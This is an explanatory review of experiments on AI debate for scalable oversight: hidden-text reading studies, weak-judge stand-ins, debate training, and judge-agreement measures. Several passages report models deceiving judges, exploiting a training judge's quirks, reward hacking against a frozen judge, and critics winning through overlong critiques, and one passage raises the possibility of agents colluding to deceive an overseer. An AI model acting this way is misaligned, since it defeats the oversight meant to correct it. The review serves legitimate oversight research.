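Quotations serve the same purpose as revealed pixels. In most of the experiments, software checks each quotation against the story and marks exact matches as verified. The judge knows that only verified quotations are sure to be genuine.

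### Arguments without an exchange

The earliest experiments with people found that arguments did not help judges answer questions. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 freelance writers to defend right and wrong answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three passages from the story. When a judge chose a writer's answer, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if the answer was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

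The 194 judges could look at the story for only 90 seconds. They had the story alone, the story with the quoted passages, or the story with both the passages and the arguments. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, grouped by which readers had found the wrong answer tempting when Pang and colleagues checked the questions.

| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Story | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
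|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and careful readers | 68.0 | 73.3 | 71.7 |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2 | 74.0 | 71.2 |
| Careful readers only | 62.5 | 72.3 | 67.7 |

Quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points in every comparison, and adding arguments reduced the gain. Of 91 judges surveyed, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some only after finding the arguments too misleading.

In the earlier experiment, the writers worked independently, so neither side could point out flaws in the other's case. A follow-up by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added rebuttals, gave judges up to five minutes for each decision and let them abstain. Judges who saw only quotations were right 74.8% of the time, compared with 72.2% for those who also read the arguments and rebuttals. When the experimenters increased the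 reward for abstaining, the figures were 66.7% and 64.7%, and about 13% of answers were wrong in both groups. None of these differences was statistically significant.

A quotation needs much more interpretation than a pixel, as one of the questions shows. The question is about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the passage in which the ship begs a passenger not to hurt himself because its masters would be displeased. The honest writer's best point was that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but no quotation can show that something is absent. The honest player in the digit game had the same problem when it could not reveal black pixels.

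### Debaters who have to reply

Michael and colleagues used a very different design, in which judges could not open the story at all. The debates were live, and 12 of the 19 participants belonged to a university debate team. Debaters gave simultaneous opening statements and then took turns. After each round, the judge could ask questions and then chose whether to continue. Each turn was limited to 750 characters, including at most 250 characters of quotations, so a full round revealed no more than 1.8% of an average story.

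The judges competed for the best average score, which for each session was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who gives the right answer 80% gets −0.32 before the charge for extra rounds, and one who gives it only 20% gets −2.32. Tossing a coin at the start, or rather saying 50% and stopping, gives −1.

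| Who argued | Protocol | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

Debate between people beat consultancy by ten points, and it was the only condition in which judges scored better than a coin flip. Judges of human consultants were right about three times in four but still scored worse than a coin flip. The penalty for extra rounds explains at most 0.2 of their loss, and most of the rest came from confident wrong answers.

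With GPT-4, debate had no advantage over consultancy, partly because GPT-4 was bad at lying. Judges were wrong 40% of the time when a human consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 13% of the time when GPT-4 did. They were wrong more often, 26% of the time, when GPT-4 argued for the right answer. Consultancy is a weak baseline only if the consultant can deceive the judge, so debate might look more useful when compared with a consultant that lies better.

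The ten-point difference between the human conditions is only modest evidence (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but added consultancy only in June, and the group of debaters changed in between. The significance test also treats every session as independent, although some shared a story or even a question. The researchers ran partial checks for these problems, but a larger experiment with randomly assigned conditions would be more convincing.

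### Language models as debaters

Khan and colleagues ran a larger experiment of this kind in which language models did the arguing. Their strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument and submitted the one that a model without access to the story rated most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, and each debater could write at most 150 words per round. A consultant could write 300 words per round, so that the judge read about the same amount in both protocols.

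Human judges were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78% with a consultant and 88% after a debate. Model judges were right 48%, 54% and 76% of the time in the same conditions. A model that could read the story reached 92.5%. Khan and colleagues did not test people who could read the story, but they expected them to reach at least the 89% that Pang and colleagues had measured. Debate therefore brought the human judges close to the accuracy of careful readers.

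Khan and colleagues also varied the debaters' strength by using different models and changing how many drafts each could choose from. Debaters who won more often led model judges to more accurate verdicts, because extra skill helped the side with the right answer more than its opponent. Verdicts became less accurate, however, as consultants became more persuasive. For oversight, whether accuracy rises or falls with persuasiveness matters more than accuracy at any one level of skill, because training an agent on a judge's verdicts amounts to training it to persuade.

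A small replication suggests that debate can improve a judge's accuracy even when debaters don't choose each argument from many drafts. In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming ran 40 questions with GPT-4 Turbo in every role and only one draft per argument. The judge was right 40% of the time without help and 82.5% after a debate. With a consultant, it was right 97.5% of the time if the consultant defended the right answer and 32.5% if not. A model that read the story scored only 85%, so the judge's higher score with honest consultants probably reflects its readiness to believe whichever consultant it heard.

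### Why the studies disagree

Debate raised human accuracy by 28 points in 2024, which is odd because arguments had no effect in 2022 on questions from the same dataset. The table lists the main differences.

| | Parrish, 90-second study | Parrish, with rebuttals | Michael | Khan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | Up to 5 minutes | Quotations only | Quotations only |
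| Who argued | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly student debaters, or GPT-4 | Language models |
| Exchange | None | One rebuttal to each side | Until the judge stopped it | Three rounds |
| Could the judge ask questions? | No | No | Yes | In some sessions |
| Compared with | Quotations without arguments | Quotations without arguments | Consultancy | Consultancy, or no help |

The last row probably explains more than the others. Parrish and colleagues gave the comparison group all the quotations, so they measured only what the arguments added. The 28-point gain measures the combined effect of quotations and arguments, because its comparison group had neither. Both results could be true if most of the gain comes from the quotations. The judges in 2022 also had less to gain from help, because they could search the story themselves and were right more than 60% of the time without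 it, whereas most judges in Michael and colleagues' study began each debate almost undecided.

The debaters' skill also played a part. Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of their writers' arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, so bad writing can't fully explain the null result. But the arguments were short, and nobody had to defend them. GPT-4 used evidence poorly in 2023. It quoted about a third as much per round as the student debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, stronger debaters used longer and more accurate quotations.

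Letting the judge ask questions seems to matter less than one might expect. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether they could ask questions or only read the transcript. In Fleming's replication, accuracy was slightly lower when the model judge asked questions (75% against 82.5%), a difference of three correct answers out of 40.

The 500-character limit may have made the arguments in 2022 less useful, since a judge can't learn much from a paragraph. But extra rounds did not help the model judges in 2024, which were most accurate after one or two. People may use a long exchange better if they don't end it early. In a quarter of the wrong verdicts on human debates, Michael and colleagues' judges had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

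### Training debaters to win

Training a model to win puts more pressure on the judge than choosing the best of 16 drafts, which is a mild form of optimisation. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an early attempt at this training, using stories hidden from the judge. Versions of Claude 2 wrote one speech for each answer, without seeing the opposing speech. The reward for a speech was the judge's score for its answer minus the score for the other answer. The judge, also based on Claude 2, learned at the same time from the correct answers to 1,586 questions.

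On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. However, Radhakrishnan found no strong relationship between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy, so the improvement seems to have come mainly from training the judge. A "blind" judge that saw only the question and the answers was right about 67% of the time throughout, which is well above chance, perhaps because some right answers sound more plausible. Quotations and arguments together therefore added only about 6 points at the start and 11 at the end. Michael and colleagues warn that the models' training data may also have included these public-domain stories.

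Arnesen and colleagues kept the judge fixed. They started with GPT-4-Turbo, which agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although only half of the consultants were defending the right answer. To correct this, they trained it on human judges' verdicts from the two earlier studies, which made it close to the kind of judge Irving and colleagues had proposed for real use.

The debaters were copies of a much smaller model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. At each turn, the model wrote two versions of a speech, and the program played the debate out to the end from each. The model then learned, without an answer key, to favour the version that left the judge more confident in its side. The trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions, up from 31%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four points. Consultants trained in the same way also became more convincing, but their judge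 became no more accurate.

After training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story. Consultants quoted less, although that change was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speech was already in their first. Arnesen and colleagues also tested the speeches on GPT-4o, which had not been used as a judge in training. Debaters who did well with the training judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. The consultants had apparently learned, in part, to exploit quirks of the training judge. Experimenters who use a stand-in judge can run the same check by adding a second judge.

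### Do arguments add anything to the quotations?

In the hidden-text experiments, the judge can't read the story, but verified quotations supply facts from it whether or not anyone argues about them. The main objection to these experiments is that debate's large lead over a judge with no help might show only that people answer better once they have read the relevant lines.

Experimenters can test this by changing one ingredient at a time.

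| What the judge gets | What the condition helps to isolate | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | Guesswork and prior knowledge | Khan, Radhakrishnan |
| Both sides' quotations | The value of evidence without argument | Khan, with model judges; Parrish, with brief access to the story |
| Both sides' arguments, no quotations | The value of argument without evidence | Khan, with model judges |
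| Quotations and arguments from two consultants who never see each other's work | The value of hearing both sides without an exchange | Arnesen |
| A debate in which each side can reply to the other | The value of replies, and of training against an opponent | Michael, Khan, Fleming, Arnesen; Parrish, in the study with rebuttals |

The results mostly support the objection. Khan and colleagues' model judges did much better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments, and worst with arguments alone. Any freedom for debaters to use their own words seemed to help the side with the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find them more natural to read and because real language models would use them. When they read the debates that human judges got wrong, they found that the most common cause was a weak case from the honest debater,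 usually because of badly chosen quotations.

Arnesen and colleagues broke the accuracy gap between consultancy and debate into parts. Their judge was right 68% of the time with a single consultant, and 72% when they averaged its verdicts on two separate consultants, one for each answer. Averaging can correct a judge that is too trusting. Suppose the judge gives a consultant's answer a probability of 80% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. A dishonest consultant alone would convince this judge. But 60% for the wrong answer means 40% for the right one, so the right answer averages 60% across the two consultants and the combined verdict is correct.

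The judge's accuracy was 75% after seeing both consultants' speeches together and 77% after a real debate. So seven of the nine points gained came from seeing both sides, without any replies between them. The other two may come from the debaters' training rather than from replies, because the debaters had trained against opponents and the consultants had not. The judge was as accurate with one-turn debates, which leave no room for rebuttal, as with two-turn ones.

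An opponent can still be useful in the quotations-only condition, because the two sides compete over what the judge sees, as they did with pixels. Michael and colleagues' judges saw 3.5% of the story in an average debate between people and 5.8% in an average consultancy, yet they were more accurate after the debates. Debate's advantage there therefore can't come from the amount of text quoted, and it probably comes from which lines the judge saw. In 52% of the wrong verdicts on human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, evidence that an opponent would have had good reason to quote.

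These experiments give fairly good evidence that rival advocates find what a judge needs to read, but little evidence that their explanations and rebuttals help. Finding the right passages would help an overseer whose archive is too big to search, but it would be much less useful to one who has all the relevant pages and can't understand them. The biggest gap is in the evidence about people, because neither Michael nor Khan showed human judges only the quotations, without the arguments or the story. Parrish and colleagues came closest, and their judges gained nothing from the arguments.

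More recent work has kept the hidden-text design. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses it to evolve debate strategies, arguing that a judge who sees only the transcript must decide on the quality of the arguments. This claim is too strong when the transcript includes verified quotations, because a quotation can settle a question even if the argument is poor. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) varied the strength of both judge and debaters. Results on QuALITY followed much the same pattern as on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The researchers saw this as a hopeful sign that a specialised overseer could cope with very persuasive agents. They caution that the design assumes the debaters oppose each other, but advanced agents might cooperate to deceive the judge.

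Other researchers have stopped hiding the text from the judge. Kenton and colleagues found debate more helpful on reading comprehension than on other reasoning tasks. Carro and colleagues repeat their warning that verified quotations and privileged access limit how much of the theory such experiments can test. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* interprets the weaker results with visible passages as a sign that some earlier gains came from retrieving evidence rather than checking it better. Its judges see the whole problem and the proposed answer. An independent critic improved their verdicts for some pairs of models, but removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. The researchers did not train any debaters, so the prospect of a reply might still matter during training, as the extra quotations from Arnesen and colleagues' debaters suggest.

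## Is a weaker language model a better stand-in?

The theory behind debate concerns a judge that can see the whole question but lacks the computing power to answer it. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. A polynomial-time judge can test whether one number is prime, but it can't count the primes up to 2ⁿ by testing every number, because the list doubles whenever n goes up by one.

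A debate reduces the count to a single test of whether one number is prime. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and she answers four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The two counts must add up to seven, so at least one of them is false. Bob picks a false count, Alice splits its range in the same way, and they continue until one number is left.

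| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge tests 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and declares Bob the winner. The judge has only had to add small numbers and test one of them. The debaters would need about 30 splits to debate the number of primes up to a billion. If Alice tells the truth throughout, Bob has no false count to attack.

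This judge sees the whole input, and with unlimited computing power it could count the primes without any debaters. If a judge with unlimited computing power saw only part of an image, it would need evidence from the debaters but could work out the arguments for itself. Hiding part of the input is therefore a reasonable way to test whether debate brings out facts, but a poor way to test whether debate helps a judge reason.

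*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls hidden information a poor proxy for a gap in ability. The obvious alternative is a judge that can read everything the debaters read but reasons less well about it.

### Making a judge less able

Experimenters usually use a smaller or older language model as the judge and a stronger one as the debaters. They can also restrict how much the judge reasons, by turning off the private reasoning that many models write before they answer or by limiting the length of the reply. Or they can give the debaters tools that the judge lacks, such as a calculator or code execution, but none of the experiments below depends on this.

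Taking reasoning away from a judge doesn't always make it less accurate. When Kenton and colleagues had their judges reason step by step before giving a verdict, accuracy stayed about the same or fell. They suggest that a weak judge that does its own reasoning may disregard the debaters' better reasoning.

A weaker model's weakness is also harder to measure than that of a judge who can't see the text. A smaller model usually knows part of the answer, and solving a problem, checking someone else's solution and following an argument about it are different skills. The experiments below show that two judges can be equally far behind their debaters at solving problems and still respond to debate in opposite ways.

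### Nine tasks, three with a hidden text

Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on 128 two-choice questions from each of nine tasks. Three tasks hid an article from the judge. Five others gave everyone the same written question, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and college-level science, and the ninth added images that everyone could see. One set of very difficult science questions was used both with a hidden article explaining the answer and without an article. The language model Gemini Pro 1.5 did all the arguing in the main comparison. It also served as a judge, alongside three weaker models.

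Debate beat consultancy on every task. The comparison with direct answering was much less favourable.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Written question visible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No gain from debate | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Debate better | Debate worse |

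On the image task, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, the difference was not significant either. Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle rows the most relevant to oversight, because they think Gemma 7B is probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 has no stronger party to learn from when everyone sees the same question. Those two rows show one small gain and one null result, which is weak evidence that debate helps a judge reason. Even in the tasks with a hidden article, every judge did best when it could read the article.

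Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the agent argued for the answer it would have chosen, rather than one assigned by coin toss. That answer was correct for 84% of the visible written questions. A lone consultant convinced the judge about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When the agent faced an opponent, judges were much better at rejecting wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

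Rejecting some right answers in order to catch wrong ones can be worthwhile even if it lowers a judge's accuracy. If an agent is right 84% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer is also right 84% of the time. A judge that accepts 90% of the right answers and rejects half of the wrong ones is right 83.6% of the time, but it accepts only half as many wrong answers. If the judge's verdicts are going to train the agent, the second judge may well be better.

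More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate in the QuALITY experiments, where the article was hidden, but made little difference when the judge could see the whole question. Kenton and colleagues suspect that their judges were at a disadvantage because developers train and test models on answering questions far more than on weighing debates. Training a judge on debates might change the result.

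In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who led the earlier study with student debaters, called these results a little disappointing. Michael concluded that models weren't yet very good at judging or debating, and expected debate to need as much human feedback as developers already put into RLHF.

Jiang and colleagues found no benefit either, on three sets of expert-level questions. They used cases where two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. After a standard debate, weaker judges chose the right answer 49.2% of the time, about the same as choosing between the two proposals at random. Jiang and colleagues propose an alternative in which the two models look for the point their disagreement depends on, and either may change its answer. Judge accuracy rose to 62.1% with this method.

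But most of that improvement may not come from better judging. When the two stronger models agree, the judge nearly always accepts their answer, so the result depends mainly on whether they find the right answer themselves. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are sincere. A judge that can't tell which of two models is right has little protection if both give the same wrong answer, by mistake or on purpose.

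### A critic the judge can use

The 2026 study *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, had more success with a judge that could see the question. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or an abstract visual puzzle. A second copy of the model, acting as critic, decided whether to agree, and a weaker judge then labelled the solution correct or incorrect. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended the solution it had chosen, with no coin toss and no critic.

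Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1 because accuracy can make a judge that accepts everything look better than it is. The F1 score for a label combines how often the judge is right when it uses the label with the share of cases deserving the label that receive it. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". When one model's solutions were right 60.8% of the time, a judge that always accepted them had 60.8% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 37.8%, because its F1 for "incorrect" was zero.

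The table compares debate with consultancy for five pairs of models. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking instead of only summarising what the others wrote.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
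| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |

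The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain when debate helped. In the first two rows the debater leads the judge by almost the same amount, 8.5 and 8.7 points, yet debate helped only the first judge. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic had almost no advantage over the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic was present. With only five pairs, this explanation is still a hypothesis. The size of the gain also depends on how the judge's prompt is worded, since a simpler prompt cut the improvement in the first row to 7.3 points.

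Where debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. The false acceptance rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while the false rejection rate stayed roughly flat. If the verdicts serve as rewards, reducing false acceptances is more useful, because accepting a wrong solution reinforces flawed reasoning, while rejecting a good one only misses a chance to reinforce good reasoning.

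It is less clear that the judges understood the problems any better. In the three successful pairs, the judge's score with a critic came within three points of the critic's own score, as we would expect if the judge simply copied the critic. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an expanded account by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, reports that the first judge in the table had a recall (the share of relevant cases labeled correctly) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to fail on harder problems, so the drop isn't all due to copying, but Elasky and colleagues think the judges were probably just copying the critics much of the time.

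Copying the critic works well as long as the critic is sincere. These critics were not trained to win debates and were free to agree with the proposer, so they had little incentive to mislead. One reader commented that the procedure sounded more like a grader with some scaffolding than like adversarial debate. The distinction matters for oversight because relying on a better-informed critic mainly moves the question of trust from one model to another.

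The expanded account also adds competition mathematics, and reports that debate beat consultancy for five of eight combinations of models and tasks. One of the new successes, for the gpt-oss pair on mathematics, looks weaker when compared with a baseline in which the judge saw only the proposed solution. Macro-F1 was 75.0% at baseline, 68.2% with consultancy and 74.6% with debate, so the proposer's extra speeches made the judge worse and debate only brought it back to about the baseline.

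### Training against a weaker judge

A judge that is accurate now may stop being accurate once an agent has trained on thousands of its verdicts. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* estimates this effect without training. The researchers generated 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, had a weaker model score them with a one-word verdict, and selected the highest-scoring ones. On programming questions, selecting the solutions that most convinced the judge lowered their accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this drop, but selecting the most effective critiques made no detectable difference. On formal proofs, adding a rebuttal to the critique lowered accuracy. The experiment covered only 28 questions in three fields.

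Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran the full training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts replace human ratings as the reward. The agent was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained during the experiment. The tasks were mathematics problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. The agent was slightly worse than the judge at solving these problems at first, but soon became better.

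In the baseline, the agent wrote a solution and the judge gave eight independent verdicts on it. The reward was the share of verdicts in the agent's favour, so six acceptances out of eight gave 0.75. In debate, the same model played both the solver and a critic, who wrote a short objection before the judge decided. The critic's reward was one minus the solver's, or 0.25 in this example. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress, except in a third condition that rewarded correct answers directly to give a rough ceiling.

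Accuracy on problems kept out of training peaked at 72.6% in the baseline, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with true labels. Debate therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 45%

of the gap between training on the judge's unaided verdicts and training on the truth.

This percentage represents only 2.1 points, and it is sensitive to the ceiling, which comes from a single training run. If that run had peaked one point higher, the share would be 37%, and if it had peaked one point lower, 57%. Kenton and colleagues estimate a probability above 99% that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

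The results after the peak are stronger evidence for debate. In the baseline, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, but with debate, accuracy stayed near its best level for many more training steps. The peak figures understate this advantage because the researchers found each peak by looking at the true answers. A developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop and could easily train well past the peak.

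The judge's own performance followed the same course. Kenton and colleagues measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a judge that is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP and TN count correct acceptances and correct rejections, and FP and FN count false acceptances and false rejections. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts nine in ten of both the right and the wrong ones. It is correct in 74 cases, but the coefficient is (72 × 2 − 18 × 8) divided by a positive number, which is 0. In the baseline, the judge's coefficient fell steadily as the agent learned to win acceptance for wrong answers. Under debate, it took much longer to fall.

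Other attempts to help the judge failed. Asking it to choose the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking than the baseline, and having the agent lay out its solution in short numbered steps lowered the peak. In preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn also did no better than the baseline, which conflicts with Arcadia Alignment's finding that a fixed critic is enough. A likely explanation is that an agent in a long training run has time to learn how to get past a fixed critic, while picking the best of a few dozen solutions optimizes much less against it.

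The researchers also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The baseline deteriorated faster, debate with one critique did better, and debate with a critique and a rebuttal did best. With the rebuttal, agents trained against the weakened judge were nearly as accurate as those trained against the normal judge with a critique alone. The normal judge had gained nothing from a rebuttal. This fits the idea that a judge that can do less of the reasoning needs to see more of the argument, and is some of the best evidence so far that debate can make up for limited ability. However, Kenton and colleagues were dissatisfied with the arguments, many of which contained unfounded claims.

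### Why the critiques needed a word limit

The 2026 result depends on a word limit for critiques, which has no counterpart in the theory. In early runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favour longer critiques whether or not they were sound. Once the critic always wins, the solver can't learn from the results which solutions are good. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for going over, restored the balance. Kenton and colleagues think that exploiting the judge is probably the normal outcome of debate training with current models unless something constrains the players.

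The word limit also has a drawback, since a subtle mistake can take more than 150 words to explain. In a separate test, a critic trained with the true answers learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on bringing the judge to the right verdict. Convincing the judge was harder than learning which solutions were right, and a word limit leaves less room to do it.

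Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update*, trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from another developer, as the judge. In their longer protocol, the critic spoke twice and had the last word. The accuracy of the proposed solutions rose during training and ended between the results for a lone consultant and for training on true labels. But after about 50 steps, the judge's agreement with the truth dropped sharply, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. A stronger judge declined in the same way, but more slowly.

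Solutions improved even as the judge got worse, perhaps partly because the training method compares eight attempts at the same problem and rewards each according to how far it is above or below their average. Suppose an effective critic lowers the acceptance rate from 90% to 20% for correct solutions and from 60% to 5% for wrong ones. The judge now rejects most correct solutions but still accepts them more often than wrong ones, so the solver still learns to prefer them. If the critic drove both rates to zero, the solver would stop learning.

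In Kenton and colleagues' baseline, the judge accepted wrong answers and accuracy fell, whereas in Wells and colleagues' debates, the judge rejected right answers and accuracy kept rising, at least until the experiment ended. The argument about false acceptances would predict this difference. But Wells and colleagues had only one run of each kind and put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts, and they caution readers against concluding too much.

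Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the choice of problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of its training problems, and they think this led Wells and colleagues to restrict its reasoning artificially. Wells and colleagues put more weight on the rules, which rewarded the critic only when the judge rejected the solution and did not penalise baseless objections. They suggest penalising critiques that the proposer can show to be spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. It isn't yet clear whether these changes would keep working or whether the models would just learn to exploit another weakness.

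### Is it the gap that matters, or the judge?

Experimenters choose a weak judge because they assume that the capability gap between judge and agent makes oversight hard. Wang (2026) tested this assumption in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* by training small models on school mathematics problems against frozen judges, without any debate. In a typical case, the share of the agent's answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%.

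Wang then compared pairs of different sizes, and the size gap between judge and agent was not decisive. A judge 6.3 times as large as its agent accepted half of the wrong answers it would at first have rejected after about 26 steps of training. A judge only 4.9 times as large as its agent took about 90 steps to reach the same point. This second judge was the larger of the two and had been better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start.

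Across 12 combinations of judge and agent, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start ended up accepting fewer wrong answers (a rank correlation of −0.69). The correlation with how far the judge trailed the agent was weaker and could be due to chance. Wang cautions that 12 cases are too few to separate the effect of the judge's initial ability from that of the gap. All but one of the judges were also at least as large as the agent, so the study provides little evidence about judges that are clearly outmatched. Still, it gives a reason to describe a judge by more than how far it trails the agent. Judges of about the same size from three developers came to accept between 37% and 85% of the wrong answers they would originally have rejected.

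### What a small model gets wrong about people

A weak model may be far more capable than the person it stands in for. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the "weak" judge in the 2026 training runs, solved about two thirds of the competition problems by itself, which very few people could do. It could often check a solution by working out the answer, so it needed the debate less than a person would. The version without private reasoning is closer to a person in this respect, although private reasoning was removed to make the judge rely on the debate, not to make it resemble a person.

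How these experiments score verdicts adds to the problem. The judge in the prime-counting debate has to settle only the last small dispute, while the judge in the mathematics experiments must decide whether the final answer is correct. A solution with a faulty step can still end in the right number, so a judge who accepts the critic's point about that step may still have to solve the problem. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage. None of these experiments made the debaters narrow their disagreement to one step that the judge could check.

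The judge may also share the debaters' blind spots. In every pair that Elasky and colleagues tested, the debater and judge came from the same developer. A judge from the critic's model family might overlook the same mistakes, which could make debate look worse than it is, but it might also follow the critic's reasoning more easily than an outsider would, which would make debate look better. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 as less persuasive than its general ability would suggest, possibly because models prefer writing that resembles their own. Testing judges from several families would show how much of a result depends on such similarities, and Wang's results suggest that it could be a lot.

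Small models also have weaknesses that people may not share. Gemini 3 Flash solved only an eighth of the abstract puzzles in Elasky and colleagues' study, though designers of such puzzles try to make them easier for people than for machines. The judges that debate failed to help mostly summarised arguments instead of checking them, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did check. A patient person with a calculator would have different weaknesses. Debate might therefore fail with a small model and work with a person, or the other way round. We can't tell which from the judge's benchmark score, so experiments need to give people and models the same debates.

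Some of these objections weaken if developers intend to use models as judges. Kenton and colleagues argue that a company may well use its previous model to judge the training of its next one. Using a smaller judge from the same family is then a fair test of the real arrangement, in which the judge and the model being trained would also share blind spots. Wells and colleagues doubt that developers would choose a weak judge. If the newest models are at least as trustworthy as older ones, it makes more sense to use the most capable model, after training it to match human verdicts on the small disputes that people can settle. On that view, experiments with weak judges are useful mainly for what they suggest about how people would oversee much stronger systems, and Wells and colleagues think studies with human judges may be a better way to investigate that.

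## Do model judges and people reach the same verdicts?

A stand-in judge can resemble people in how often it is right, in which protocols it judges best under, or in the verdict it gives on each debate. Which of these matters depends on the experiment. A researcher choosing between debate and consultancy needs a stand-in that ranks the two protocols as people would, even if it is more accurate than people under both. Individual verdicts matter when they are used to train an agent, because the agent adapts to its judge's particular mistakes.

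Two judges can be equally accurate and still disagree most of the time. Suppose a person and a model judge the same 100 two-choice debates and each get 70 right. They agree on every debate if they get the same 30 wrong, but they disagree on 60 if their mistakes don't overlap.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compare the observed agreement with what chance would produce. Two judges with accuracies p and q who make their mistakes independently are both right or both wrong in a share of cases equal to

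pq + (1 − p)(1 − q),

which is 58% when both are 70% accurate. A measure called Cohen's kappa then rescales the result:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance. For the two judges above, agreement on 79 debates gives a kappa of 0.5, and agreement on 40 gives −0.43.

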